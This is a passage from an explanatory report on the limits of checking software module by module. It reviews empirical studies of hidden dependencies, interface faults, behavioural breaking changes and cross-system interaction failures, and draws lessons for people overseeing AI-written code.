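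These measurements count only dependencies that are visible in the code, such as one file calling a function in another. A program with a low propagation cost could still have modules that depend on each other in ways no tool can read from the code.

### Files that change together

Version histories give some idea of how common hidden dependencies are. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) sets out a way to look for them in Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics, by comparing which files people change in the same pull request with which files declare a dependency on each other. Two files that often change together without a declared dependency probably have a hidden one. If one file imports another and they never change together, the interface between them is probably stable.

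Oliva and Gerosa (2011), in *On the interplay between structural and logical dependencies in open-source software*, examined 150,000 changes in Apache Software Foundation projects. They found no structural dependency in 91% of the file pairs linked by the change history.

That figure overstates the problem, since files can change together for trivial reasons. A programmer might update the copyright notice in all of them, or save two unrelated repairs as one change. The figure is also weak evidence about the strongest links. *Enhancing Software Maintenance* (2024) describes a tool that predicts which methods (small units of code within a class) will change together, and reports a manual inspection of 20 of its top-ranked pairs. Fifteen had a direct dependency, but 12 of those were within a single class, where most programmers would expect a connection. Of the other eight pairs, three had a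 direct call and five had no direct dependency, although they implemented closely related functions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that hidden links between classes are common even among the pairs the tool ranks highest.

At least some of the hidden links are real design problems. In *Detecting Software Modularity Violations*, Wong, Cai and colleagues (2011) looked for components that changed together although the modular structure implied they should change separately. They searched 15 releases of Hadoop Common, part of a system for processing large data sets, and 10 releases of the Eclipse project's Java tools. In hundreds of cases, developers had recognised the design problem or restructured the code in later versions.

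How much of a program this affects varies widely. In *Architecture Anti-patterns*, Mo, Cai and colleagues studied 15 open-source and four commercial projects. In every open-source project, at least a quarter of the files had changed more than once together with another file that they had no structural link to. The share reached 58% in the database HBase. In three of the commercial projects the share was between 4% and 11%, and in the fourth it was 56%.

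In all 19 projects, files with hidden partners took part in more bug fixes than other files, but much of this may only reflect how often people edit them. A file that changes often has more chances to change alongside another file and to be part of a bug fix. In Hadoop, files with hidden partners changed about ten times as often as other files (16.8 times on average, against 1.6) but took part in only about one and a half times as many bug fixes (1.6 against 1.1). In Avro, a system for storing and exchanging data, however, the ratio between the two groups was slightly higher for bug fixes than for changes.

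Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues (2009), in *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures*, compared hidden and visible dependencies more directly, using eight years of development by 154 developers. Every kind of dependency they examined made code more prone to faults. Hidden dependencies, inferred from files changing together, explained most of the variation in faults, and dependencies visible in the code explained less. An overseer who saw only the visible dependencies would therefore have the less informative set.

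### Neighbours and failures at Microsoft

Visible dependencies are still informative. In *Using Software Dependencies and Churn Metrics to Predict Field Failures*, Nagappan and Ball combined dependency data with measures of how much the code had changed to predict which parts of Windows Server 2003 would fail after release. About 73% of the parts they flagged did fail, and they flagged about 75% of the parts that failed.

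It is harder to tell whether a faulty module makes the modules that rely on it fail. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues first surveyed Microsoft developers for *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Dependency Neighborhoods and Failures*. Of the 110 who replied, 99 thought that depending on a component with many past failures raises the risk of failure. The researchers then compared Windows Vista components that failed in the six months after release with components that didn't.

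In Vista, the developers' belief was wrong. A component's failures had no significant relationship with its neighbours' failures or with how thoroughly Microsoft had tested those neighbours. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that failures mostly stay inside the component where they start. Failing components did tend to depend on neighbours with more methods and more closely connected classes, but the code inside those neighbours was, if anything, less complex. They took this as a sign that complicated interfaces cause more trouble than the complicated code behind them.

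The Vista result would be very good news for interface checking if it held everywhere, but it didn't hold in Eclipse, a widely used programming environment. Failing files there tended to have neighbours with more complex code and more past failures. The researchers suspect that the two projects' different ways of working explain the contrast. The Vista result does show that faults don't automatically spread along every dependency, but not that boundaries contain most failures, because the researchers report which differences were statistically significant without saying how large they were.

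### Relying on what nobody promised

Even a well-placed boundary can fail to hide a module's details once people start using the module. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed what programmers call Hyrum's law: with enough users, the terms of the contract don't matter, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

Suppose Parnas had corrected his mistake and left the order of the shifts unspecified. The current shifting module happens to return the original line first. Someone writing an output module notices this and prints the first shift in bold. An AI agent then replaces the shifting module with one that returns the shifts alphabetically. The new module meets its contract, but the output module now prints the wrong lines in bold.

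Something similar happened in 2010, when users of Fedora Linux reported distorted sound from Adobe's Flash player. The cause was a new version of memcpy, a standard function that copies a block of memory. Its contract had always required that the source and destination not overlap. Flash sometimes broke this rule, but the old version copied in a direction that happened to give the right result. The new version copied in the other direction on some processors, which the contract allowed, and scrambled the sound.

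Checking Flash's calls against memcpy's precondition would have revealed the mistake. In the index example, the output module breaks no precondition, so the same check would find nothing. Tests would also pass, as long as they used the old shifting module. A proof that the output module prints the right line in bold would fail, because it could rely only on the shifting module's contract, which doesn't specify order.

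Designers can also make unpromised behaviour hard to rely on. The programming language Go does not guarantee the order in which a program goes through the entries of a map, a type of lookup table. Its designers randomized the order, so a program that needs a fixed order is likely to fail during testing.

Declared interfaces also change. Many libraries follow semantic versioning, a numbering scheme in which only a new major version, such as 3.0 after 2.7, may break programs that use the library. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic Versioning and Impact of Breaking Changes in the Maven Repository*, found that about a third of Java library releases contained a breaking change, and that minor releases were as likely to contain one as major releases. Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Breaking Bad?* but found that 83.4% of upgrades followed the rules.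 Breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the programs that used the libraries, mostly because the changes were to parts that nobody used.

Both studies looked for changes that a compiler can detect, such as a deleted function or a different input type. Changes in behaviour are harder to detect. *A Study on Behavioral Backward Incompatibilities of Java Software Libraries* (Mostafa, Rodriguez and Wang, 2017) ran tests across 68 pairs of consecutive versions from 15 popular libraries. It found incompatible behaviour in 52 pairs, and the documentation and release notes didn't describe most of it well. Some of those changes would never affect a real user, since a library's own tests can check details that nobody else relies on. But an overseer who compared only the old and new declarations would have missed the incompatibilities.

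Modules can also depend on assumptions about the system around them. In *Architectural Mismatch* (1995), Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom describe building a design tool from four existing parts, including a database and a toolkit for graphical interfaces. They expected it to take six months and one person-year of work. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was slow and hard to maintain.

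Much of the trouble came from assumptions that did not appear in any interface. For example, several parts were written on the assumption that they would control the program's main loop, the code that waits for the next event and decides how to handle it. The combined program needed a single main loop, so the team had to modify some of the parts. Each part's list of functions could be accurate and complete without showing this conflict, because the assumption was about who calls the functions and when.

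### Splitting a system into services

One way to enforce boundaries is to turn modules into separate programs. In a system of microservices, each service typically has its own database and communicates with the others over a network, so no service can quietly read another's data in memory. Eldenk and Çetin (2025), in *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition*, describe what happened when their employer, the American healthcare company Carbon Health, began splitting its main program in 2021. They classified 107 incidents from June 2020 to February 2025, some of them under more than one heading. Four of the ten categories show the pattern:

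| Category of incident | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database problems | 2 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Fetching too much data | 1 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Moving or restructuring code | 0 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Breaking changes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Developers had often written database queries that combined tables from different parts of the business. The company banned these queries and made each part fetch another part's data through its interface. Database problems fell, but at first slow or wasteful work showed up in the application code instead, and the restructuring itself caused 13 incidents in 2022.

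Some of the new problems resembled Garlan's. Several services switched to a type of database in which a change can take a moment to become visible everywhere. Most of the application code relied on changes being visible immediately, so it sometimes crashed when the data it needed hadn't arrived.

Most categories then declined. It is hard to say how much the services contributed, because the company also grew from about 10 developers in 2020 to 100 in 2022, then shrank to 30 by 2025. It had been under heavy load from COVID vaccination and testing in 2021, and its incident reports became less detailed after 2024. Most features and about three-quarters of the database tables also never left the main program. Eldenk and Çetin mainly credit dividing that program into modules with explicit interfaces, which they did alongside the split, rather than putting a network between modules.

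Breaking changes, the category most directly about interfaces, didn't decline over years of work on boundaries. These were accidental changes that made services incompatible with each other or with the web and mobile apps. There were four in 2021 and four in 2024, while the total across all categories fell from 39 to 17, so their share rose from about 10% to 24%. The counts are small, and Eldenk and Çetin found no connection between breaking changes and the split in either direction.

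### If the overseer reads only declared interfaces

An overseer who reads only declared interfaces will miss three things these studies found: files that have to change together but have no declared link, callers that rely on behaviour the interface doesn't guarantee, and assumptions about the rest of the system. Any of these can make it unsafe for an AI agent to replace a module with another that meets the same contract.

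The overseer can look for some of this without reading the code inside every module. A program can list pairs of modules that repeatedly changed together despite having no declared dependency, and someone can examine those pairs instead of all 19,900 in the earlier example. This requires a change history, which newly generated software doesn't have. When Carbon Health replaced an implementation, it ran the old and new versions side by side, compared their results on real data and moved users over gradually. Such a comparison can reveal changes in behaviour that the contract doesn't cover, but only in cases that come up during the trial.

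Interfaces that keep changing use up the time that interface checking is meant to save. Mo and colleagues call a file an unstable interface if more than about ten other files depend on it and often change along with it. In HBase, 48% of files belonged to a group made up of an unstable interface and the files that change with it. Across the projects, this was one of the two patterns most strongly associated with bug fixes. At the earlier illustrative rates, every change to such an interface would take the overseer about five hours, with 3 hours 20 minutes spent rereading a 100-line formal contract and 1 hour 40 minutes spent rechecking ten callers at ten minutes each.

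The benefits of good boundaries are also well supported. The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (2007), in which MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin followed a successful commercial program through six major releases over 15 years. They compared components within a single product, so differences between companies or markets can't explain the results. Components with many connections to others were harder to maintain, meaning that their dependencies had more surprise changes unrelated to any new feature. They were also more likely to survive from one release to the next, which the researchers take as a sign that they were harder to remove or replace.

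Heavily connected components may also do the most important work, which would give developers other reasons to keep and alter them. But MacCormack and colleagues cite a study of 23 applications over 20 years that fits the result. In that study, applications that used more standard components had fewer and smaller modifications later. They measured connections by counting function calls between files, which software can do automatically. An overseer could therefore identify the most connected modules first, then read their code as well as their contracts.

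## How many faults lie between modules rather than inside them?

Checking each module separately is a good way to find faults inside modules but often misses faults between them, so the share of faults that lie between modules matters to an overseer. Version histories show that modules affect each other in ways nobody declared, but they don't measure that share. Since the early 1980s, several teams have measured it by sorting the faults in real projects. In three of the best-known counts, interface faults made up 39%, 49% and 68% of the total.

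### Counts from real projects

In all three studies, an interface fault is one that involves "structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". For example, it is an interface fault if a payment module sends the ledger an amount in pounds when the ledger expects pence, but an implementation fault if the module adds up its own fees wrongly.

*Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) examined records of the changes developers made while building medium-sized satellite software, and found that interface faults were the largest class, at 39%. *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, a 1987 update by Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist, completed their analysis of a large real-time system, meaning one that has to respond to events within time limits. They classed 68% of its faults as interface faults.

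Neither figure accounts for how much trouble each fault caused. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, studied this at AT&T, using one release of a system with more than a million lines of C code. They sent a questionnaire to the person responsible for each design or coding fault found in testing. Respondents picked one of 22 fault types, rated how hard the fault was to reproduce and reported how long the repair took. Perry and Stieg treated 16 of the types as interface faults, and these made up 49% of the total.

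Interface faults took 50% of the effort spent finding faults and 56% of the effort spent fixing them. The average interface fault therefore took about a third more work to fix than the average implementation fault (56/49 divided by 44/51 is about 1.3). One common type was an unexpected dependency on another part of the system. Developers could reproduce 78% of these faults at will, but 38% took six days or more to fix, compared with 22% of all faults. Race conditions, in which parts of a program use shared data in the wrong order, were both hard to find and slow to fix, and developers could reproduce only 12% of them at will.

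People made these estimates from memory, in a questionnaire they filled in one to nine months after fixing the fault. About a third of the questionnaires never came back, and management did not let Perry and Stieg check the answers. The effort needed to find a fault was also only ranked from 1 to 4, on a scale they called suggestive.

Two smaller sources support the same conclusion but don't give a comparable percentage. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) reviews a 1991 study by Nakajo of four products, two of them firmware. Two major error patterns in those products came from misunderstandings of hardware or software interfaces, and two more came from misconceptions about what the system or a module was supposed to do.

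In 1993, Lutz examined software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) reports that the sample had 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers discovered them while running the parts together during integration and system testing. Lutz found that safety-related errors arose most often from requirements. A module can meet its contract and still be dangerous if the requirement behind the contract is wrong or missing, so some of the worst faults may lie neither inside a module nor between modules.

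### How many components a repair touches

Another way to measure the problem is to look at where developers made repairs. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012) did this in *Exploring the missing link* for a NASA mission whose software had 21 large components, over 8,000 files and millions of lines of code. The mission's records linked each failure, including problems that testers caught before release, to every change developers made because of it.

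Of 1,257 failures, 82% led to changes only in the component that had failed, 15% led to changes in that component and at least one other, and 3% led to changes only in other components. Project staff attributed the last group to components sharing data and to the quickest repair sometimes being in a different component. One failure led to changes in 41 components, some of them outside the 21 that the study covered.

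How much repairs spread to other components depended on the level of the component that failed. The mission's software had three levels, with one component at the top, six below it and the rest at the bottom. When the top component failed, 1% of the resulting changes were in other components, compared with an average of 44% when a component at the bottom failed. Across all failures, 26% of changes were outside the failed component, and 73% of those stayed within the same branch of the design. About 7% of all changes therefore crossed from one branch to another (0.26 × 0.27).

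This is more useful to an overseer than the overall percentage because it suggests checking combinations of modules within a branch first, then between the branches that work together most closely. In the NASA software, two branches that jointly performed mission operations accounted for many of the repairs that spanned branches.

### Why an average would be misleading

It is tempting to average these figures and call the result the share of faults that cross modules. But the studies measured different things.

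Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova counted where people made repairs, which can differ from where the fault was. In the earlier example, module f could return 0 but module g needed at least 1. That fault involves both modules, but a programmer can fix it by changing only f. Conversely, a bad decision inside one module can force changes in many others. Their count also included changes to documents, and in 39% of failures developers changed only the requirements.

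The share of faults that lie between modules also depends on how large the modules are. The NASA components averaged nearly 400 files each, so a fault between two files would usually count as internal to one component. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova cite a study by Eldh and colleagues of 362 failures in Ericsson telecommunications software, in which more than 34% of the repairs involved more than one file. If an AI agent writes modules of a few files each, the NASA figure of 18% is probably too low for them.

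The counts also began at different points in a project. At AT&T, three to five people reviewed each piece of code and developers tested the pieces separately before the fault records started. Those checks probably removed more internal faults than interface faults, which would raise the interface share among the remaining faults. Basili and Perricone's data came from the development of a new system, while Perry and Stieg studied a later release of an old one, with 15–20% new code.

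Sorting the faults also takes a good deal of judgement. Perry and Stieg classed whole fault types as either interface or implementation, and described the result as rough. They counted "other" faults, 5.8% of the total, as implementation faults. If all of those were interface faults, the interface share would be 55% instead of 49%.

The shared definition is also too broad, because it covers any misuse of something outside the module. If a programmer calls the transfer operation with the amount and the target account in the wrong order, that is an interface fault under this definition. But a compiler that checks types will usually reject the call, and a reader who has the contract can see the mistake without opening the transfer module. The faults that matter most to an overseer are visible only when two or more modules are considered together, and none of these studies counted them separately.

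### What today's tools would catch

Compilers catch more interface errors now than when these counts were made. In the 1980s, C compilers often did not check whether a call in one file matched the function's definition in another. Most compilers for typed languages now do. If most of the old interface faults were type errors, the old percentages would be a poor guide to modern software.

Perry and Stieg's list of fault types allows a rough test. The shares below are theirs, and the last column is a judgement about current tools.

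| Type of interface fault | Share of all design and coding faults | Can tools catch it today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badly structured or incomprehensible interfaces | 11.4% | Rarely |
| Changes that clashed with earlier or simultaneous work | 9.3% | Only if the edits overlap or break a build or test |
| Unexpected dependencies | 8.0% | Only if they are visible in the code |
| Misuse of basic operations, data structures or resources | 6.0% | Often |
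| Race conditions | 4.3% | Often, in some languages |
| Missing or inadequate functions in other modules | 3.6% | Rarely |
| Wrong handling of errors | 3.3% | Sometimes |
| Six rarer types | 3.3% | Varies |

Suppose, generously, that modern tools catch every fault in the rows for misuse, race conditions and error handling. That removes 13.6 percentage points of interface faults. The same tools would also catch implementation faults. If they caught all the "language pitfalls", such as typing = instead of == in C, that would remove another 3.5 points. Interface faults would then make up 35.6 of the remaining 82.9 points, so their share would fall only from 49% to 43%.

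This calculation could be wrong if some of the types in the "rarely" rows contain many simple type errors, since Perry and Stieg didn't break those types down further. But the developers' own answers suggest that automatic checking would have prevented only a limited share of faults. For each fault, the developers chose the most useful way to prevent it. One option was to enforce the rules for code inspection and the use of checking tools such as lint, a program that looks for suspicious C code. They chose this option for 13.3% of all faults, and only a third of those were interface faults, so it was the preferred remedy for about 9% of interface faults.

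More recent evidence also suggests that the remaining faults are mostly about meaning. In a 2014 paper, Tan and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, Mozilla's software and the Apache web server. Most were "semantic" bugs, in which the code did not do what the requirements or the programmer intended, rather than mistakes in managing memory or coordinating simultaneous work. A type checker cannot determine what the programmer intended. But Tan and colleagues classified bugs by cause, not by whether they crossed a module boundary, so their results cannot be used to update the old percentages.

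In every old count that used this definition, interface faults were a large minority or a majority, and better tools probably haven't changed that. But the share in a new AI-written system could be well outside the range of 39% to 68%, especially if its module boundaries are unusually good or bad.

### The faults that module checks leave behind

Even without an exact share, an overseer can work out how much depends on it. Take 1,000 faults, and let s be the share that cross modules. If module checks catch a fraction a of the internal faults and a fraction b of the cross-module faults, the number left is:

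1,000 × [(1 − s)(1 − a) + s(1 − b)]

We assume that module checks catch 95% of internal faults but only 10% of cross-module faults, and that strong, precise contracts raise the cross-module rate to 80%. No study measured these rates. We chose round numbers to make the effect of s easy to see.

| Share of faults that cross modules | Internal faults left | Cross-module faults left | Total left | Total left with strong contracts |
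| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 180 | 220 | 80 |
| 39% | 31 | 351 | 382 | 109 |
| 49% | 26 | 441 | 467 | 124 |
| 68% | 16 | 612 | 628 | 152 |

The first row is close to the 18% of failures in the NASA study that led to changes outside the failed component. The other rows use the shares from the three counts of interface faults, treating every interface fault as a cross-module fault.

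In the 39% case, a module check that caught every internal fault would still leave 351 of 1,000 faults. Raising the catch rate for cross-module faults from 10% to 18% would do about as much good as perfecting the module check. An organisation that already checks its modules well should therefore put most of any extra effort into checking how they fit together, unless cross-module faults are very rare.

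Strong contracts do much better under these assumptions, but 80% is probably the most doubtful of the three catch rates. The AT&T developers were less optimistic. They preferred formal interface specifications as the remedy for about 11% of interface faults, and formal requirements for another 12% or so. They most often chose a more informal method, for about a quarter of interface faults, in which people walk through how the application's processes and data interact.

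If strong contracts caught only 22% of cross-module faults, roughly the combined share of responses that chose the two formal remedies, about 335 of the 1,000 faults would remain in the 39% case. This estimate is pessimistic because each respondent could choose only one remedy per fault, and a contract might also have caught faults for which a respondent chose a walk-through. Perry and Stieg add that the answers may reflect a general bias against formal methods in the United States. Machines can also now write and check formal specifications that would have taken people a long time in 1992.

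The causes of the AT&T faults give another reason for caution. Of the faults caused by missing or incomplete requirements, 80% were interface faults, compared with 45% of those caused by ambiguous requirements. A missing clause is much harder for someone reading a contract to notice than an ambiguous one. Farchi's first transfer contract, for example, lacked a clause tying the source account to its owner.

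The calculation also treats every fault as equally serious, although the AT&T interface faults took longer to fix and a single fault on a spacecraft can end a mission. It starts from all faults before any checking, while Perry and Stieg counted the faults that remained after code review and separate testing. If those earlier checks had removed many internal faults, the cross-module share of all faults would have been lower than 49%, and fewer faults would be left than the table suggests. The counts also don't cover failures between whole systems in production, where each system may be working as its developers intended.

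### How an internal fault looks from outside

Module checks also miss some internal faults. An overseer might hope to notice those by watching the interface while the software runs, since a broken module would presumably return an error or an obviously wrong answer. Testing tools often make a similar assumption. To test how a program copes with a faulty component, they leave the component unchanged and replace its results with error codes or corrupted values.

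Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, checked whether faults in code produce errors like these. They tested three widely used C libraries: SQLite (a database engine), Libxml2 (which reads and writes XML documents) and Libbzip2 (which compresses data). A tool made 2,957 faulty versions, each with one small change such as a missing function call or condition. The changes followed patterns that earlier researchers had found among bugs in released software, so the "actual" errors in the title came from realistic but artificial faults.

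For each library, the researchers first ran a test program with the correct version. They recorded every value the library returned and everything it wrote to memory that the test program could reach. They then repeated the run with a faulty version and looked for the first call whose results differed. They ignored later differences because those could have come from the test program reacting to the first wrong result.

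In 61.8% of the runs, the fault had no visible effect at the interface and the output was correct. Some of these faults might have shown up with different inputs, so correct behavior at the interface is weak evidence that a module has no faults. In another 443 runs, about 15%, the library gave the program corrupted data but the final output was still correct. Testing only the whole program's output would have missed all of these faults too.

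Watching return values would also have missed many faults that caused failures. Wrong return values were 75.6% as common as runs that crashed, hung or gave wrong output for Libbzip2, 40.9% for Libxml2 and 22.5% for SQLite. A C function can return a success code while also filling in a data structure that belongs to the caller. If the fault affects only the data structure, the return value looks normal. The median fault corrupted between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library, whereas testing tools commonly corrupt a few bits or bytes.

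Natella, Winter and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, extended the work in 2020 to 10,287 faults in ten C and C++ programs, including a video compressor, a path-finding program and a program that plays Go. They looked at the runs in which a component either corrupted the interface data or signalled an error, for example by returning an error code or stopping the program:

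- In 45.8% of these runs, the component corrupted the data and signalled nothing.
- In 38.2%, it signalled an error without corrupting the data.
- In 16.0%, it did both.

When a component passed on corrupted data, it did so without any signal about three-quarters of the time (45.8 out of 61.8). In 13.6% of the runs with both corruption and a signal, the signal came more than ten calls after the corruption, by which time the rest of the program might have used the bad data.

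Many wrong values were also plausible. Most of the corrupted data were whole numbers, and common errors among these were values such as 0 or 1 and values close to the correct one. Suppose a faulty transfer module leaves an account with 4,990 instead of 5,000. A monitor that only checks that balances are positive and not unusually large would accept this.

The transfer contract from the first section would catch it, because its postcondition specifies exactly how much the source balance must fall. This is a strong reason to check postconditions every time a module runs rather than rely on error codes and rough plausibility checks. Natella and colleagues similarly recommend checking the meaning of interface data. But the monitor has to check everything the module could have changed. The clause that every other balance stays the same is easy to write, but testing it directly after each transfer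 means comparing every account in the bank. A monitor that checked only the two accounts in the transfer would do less work but would miss damage to a third.

An overseer would also have a harder job than these researchers. The researchers could compare each faulty run with a correct one, but newly written software has no correct version. Both studies used programs or test runs that did one thing at a time, so they leave out faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous work.

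In the 39% case, module checks left about 31 internal faults. If all of them eventually corrupted interface data or triggered an error signal, at the rates Natella and colleagues found, about 14 would corrupt data without triggering a signal. Exact postcondition checks could expose many of those 14, but they would help less with the 351 cross-module faults, which can occur even when every postcondition holds.

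## How do systems fail when every module meets its specification?

In an interaction failure, the system fails even though every module meets its specification, so rechecking the modules won't reveal anything to repair.

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied such failures in cloud computing, where companies build services by connecting large systems that different teams write and maintain. An upstream system sends requests to a downstream system, for example to store a file or provide computing power. Tang and colleagues count an event as an interaction failure only if neither system has a bug by its own specification. The cause is a discrepancy between the two systems, both of which may be running normally. If the downstream system breaks and the upstream one can't handle the failure, they call it a dependency failure.

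These systems are much larger than the modules in the earlier examples, but the overseer is in the same position. Each system has its own maintainers, and other systems are supposed to depend only on its interface.

### How common interaction failures are

Tang and colleagues first read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft Azure and all 15 that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had published as summaries. They judged 11 of the 55, or 20%, to be interaction failures. These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted outside services that relied on the cloud provider.

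Cloud companies usually report only their worst incidents, so the 20% describes severe outages. If the 55 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 12% to 32%. The reports also often gave so little detail that the researchers had to use their own judgement.

They also searched the bug databases of seven open-source systems that companies often run together, and found 1,428 serious, resolved issues that named at least two of the systems. They inspected a random sample of 360. Of these, 120 were interaction failures, 26 were dependency failures, and the other 214 were not really cross-system issues.

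The study also says that interaction failures are common in open-source systems, at 37%. That figure is the share of suspected cross-system problems that turned out to be interaction failures, not a share of all failures. It comes from an older collection of bugs from 2011 to 2014, in which 105 issues met the researchers' criteria and were already labeled as possibly involving more than one system. Of these, 39 were interaction failures, 15 were dependency failures and 51 did not cross systems. The matching figure for the newer sample is 120 out of 360, or 33%.

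The confirmed cross-system failures are more informative. Interaction failures made up 39 of 54 in the older collection (72%) and 120 of 146 in the newer one (82%). Most failures that crossed a system boundary were therefore not caused by a breakdown of the system on the other side. These shares are probably somewhat high, because a bug database may list a crash only under the system that crashed, and the search would then miss it.

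### A size of −1, a usage of 0 and a half-second wait

Spark, a system for processing large data sets, can read files from HDFS, a system for storing such data. Spark's code required file sizes to be at least 0, but HDFS gave the size of compressed files as −1. Spark therefore rejected valid files, and its jobs failed.

A type check would not have helped, since both systems expected a whole number. As with modules f and g, the guarantee was weaker than the requirement, because HDFS guaranteed a size of at least −1 and Spark required at least 0. Anyone who compared the two conditions in writing would have seen the problem.

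A Google outage had a similar but less obvious cause. A monitoring system reported how much capacity Google's User-ID system was using, and a quota system used those reports to set its quota. A monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of 0. The quota system treated this as the expected load and cut the quota, which caused a major outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

In this case, the two contracts could have matched. Suppose the monitor guarantees a number of at least 0 and the quota system requires a number of at least 0. The guarantee implies the requirement, so a proof checker would accept it. The mismatch is in whether 0 means "no demand" or "no measurement". To expose it, the contract would have to require that the number equal the actual usage, which a deregistered monitor cannot guarantee, or include a separate value for "unknown".

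The last of the three cases depends on speed. Flink, another data-processing system, gets its computing power from YARN, which hands it out in units called containers. Flink requested the containers it needed every 500 milliseconds, and reduced its count of missing containers only when YARN confirmed that it had allocated some. YARN took longer than that on large requests, so Flink asked again for everything still outstanding, plus whatever else it needed. Xu and Sun point out in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that YARN treated these repeats as new requests.

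Suppose Flink needs one more container in each round and YARN hasn't responded yet. Flink requests 1 container, then 2, then 3, so after three rounds YARN has received 6 requests for 3 containers. After 90 rounds, or 45 seconds, it has received 90 × 91 / 2 = 4,095 requests for 90 containers. These requests overload YARN, which delays its responses further. In the real case, the number of requests also reached the thousands.

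Flink's method worked as long as YARN responded within half a second, so tests that used only small jobs would not have revealed the failure.

Tang and colleagues also cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 because one team's software used metric units and another's used US units. The example fits their definition poorly because NASA's investigators found that the written interface specification required metric units. One team's software had therefore violated the specification, and checking the software against it would have revealed the error.

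### What the systems disagreed about

The 120 open-source failures fall into three groups, according to what the systems were doing at the time.

| Activity | Failures | Causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanging data | 61 | Wrong assumptions about how an operation behaves (18), unsupported operations (15), confused data types (12), unspoken conventions (9), undefined values such as −1 (7) |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 | Settings ignored or overridden (18), settings wrong for that combination of systems (10), mishandled settings (2), monitoring (9) |
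| Scheduling and allocating resources | 20 | Misused operations (13), inconsistent views of the system's state (5), missing features (2) |

Of the 61 data failures, 35 involved tables and none involved simple key-value pairs. A table has column names, data types and conventions that both systems must interpret the same way, and Spark's developers wrote 45 converters to read Hive's tables. This fits the Windows Vista study's suggestion that complicated interfaces cause more trouble than complicated code behind them. But the systems may also have used tables more often, so the counts don't prove that tables are riskier per use.

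Configuration failures can occur even when every setting is valid where somebody wrote it. In one case, Spark merged Hive's settings with Hadoop's and overwrote some of Hive's. In another, involving Flink and YARN, the same memory settings meant different things depending on which YARN scheduler was in use.

About three-quarters of the failures (89 of 120) involved crashes, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people report crashes more readily than quiet errors. A crash is easy for testers to notice once a test reaches the combination that causes it, but few tests do. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that components work together, involved other systems that Spark depends on.

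More basically, many of these systems had little written specification to meet. Xu and Sun note that formal descriptions of interfaces between systems are rare and that nobody specifies what should happen after an error. "Not buggy by its own specification" may then mean only that no written rule prohibited what the system did. Many of these cases are therefore evidence of missing contracts and don't show that a thorough contract would have failed.

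### Repairs that leave the disagreement in place

Developers merged repairs for 115 of the 120 failures. In 46 of them (40%), they only added a check or improved error handling. Spark's developers, for example, changed their condition from "at least 0" to "at least −1". Spark then accepted compressed files, but any other program that reads from HDFS could still have the same bug.

The other 69 repairs changed how the systems interact. Flink's developers began with workarounds. In May 2019 they made the 500-millisecond interval adjustable, and in November they rewrote the code so that starting containers no longer blocked Flink from handling YARN's responses.

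The upstream developers made the repair in all but one case. They had more reason to, and a change to the downstream system might have caused failures for its other users. Each upstream team may therefore have to discover the same problem for itself. When Tang and colleagues tested newer versions of Spark and Hive together, they found 15 further discrepancies.

Their most useful finding for an overseer is that most of the repairs were in connectors, the dedicated modules where many systems keep their code for communicating with another system. Connectors made up less than 5% of the code but received 68 of the 115 repairs, or 59%. Some of the faults may have started elsewhere, but an overseer with time to read only a little code should probably read the connectors.

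### When two correct features contradict each other

Long before cloud computing, telephone engineers met a related problem they called feature interaction. Telephone companies sold optional features that worked well separately but could interfere with each other when a customer bought several. Pamela Zave studied the problem for many years at AT&T.

Take call waiting and call forwarding. With call waiting, a subscriber who is already on the phone hears a tone when somebody else calls, and can switch to the new call. With one version of call forwarding, a call that arrives while the line is busy goes to another number. Suppose a subscriber has both:

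1. The subscriber is talking to Alice.
2. Bob calls. Because the line is in use, the preconditions of both features hold.
3. Call waiting must keep Bob's call on this line and play a tone.
4. Call forwarding must send Bob's call to the other number.

If two features specify different responses to a busy phone line, no program can satisfy both specifications. Each specification is written as if no other feature responded to a busy line. Somebody has to decide which feature takes priority, and neither specification covers that decision.

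One feature can also defeat another's purpose without contradicting its specification. For example, a parent blocks calls from a child's phone to a certain number, but the child reaches that number by calling a friend whose phone forwards all calls to it. The blocking feature correctly checks the number the child dials, and the forwarding feature correctly forwards the call. The block fails because its specification covers only the number dialled, while the parent wanted to prevent the conversation.

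An AI agent that adds features one request at a time could easily do the same to the bank's scheduled transfers. One request is to retry a failed transfer the next morning, and another is to tell customers when a transfer fails so that they can pay by hand. Both features work, but if a customer pays by hand that evening and the retry succeeds in the morning, the bank takes the payment twice.

An overseer can find contradictions between features from the contracts alone, by looking for two features whose preconditions can hold together but whose postconditions cannot. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs, but a machine can do much of the searching if the contracts are in formal logic. The blocked call and the double payment violate global properties, so to find failures like these, someone first has to state what the parent or the bank wants, such as "no payment is taken twice".

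### Overload that outlasts its cause

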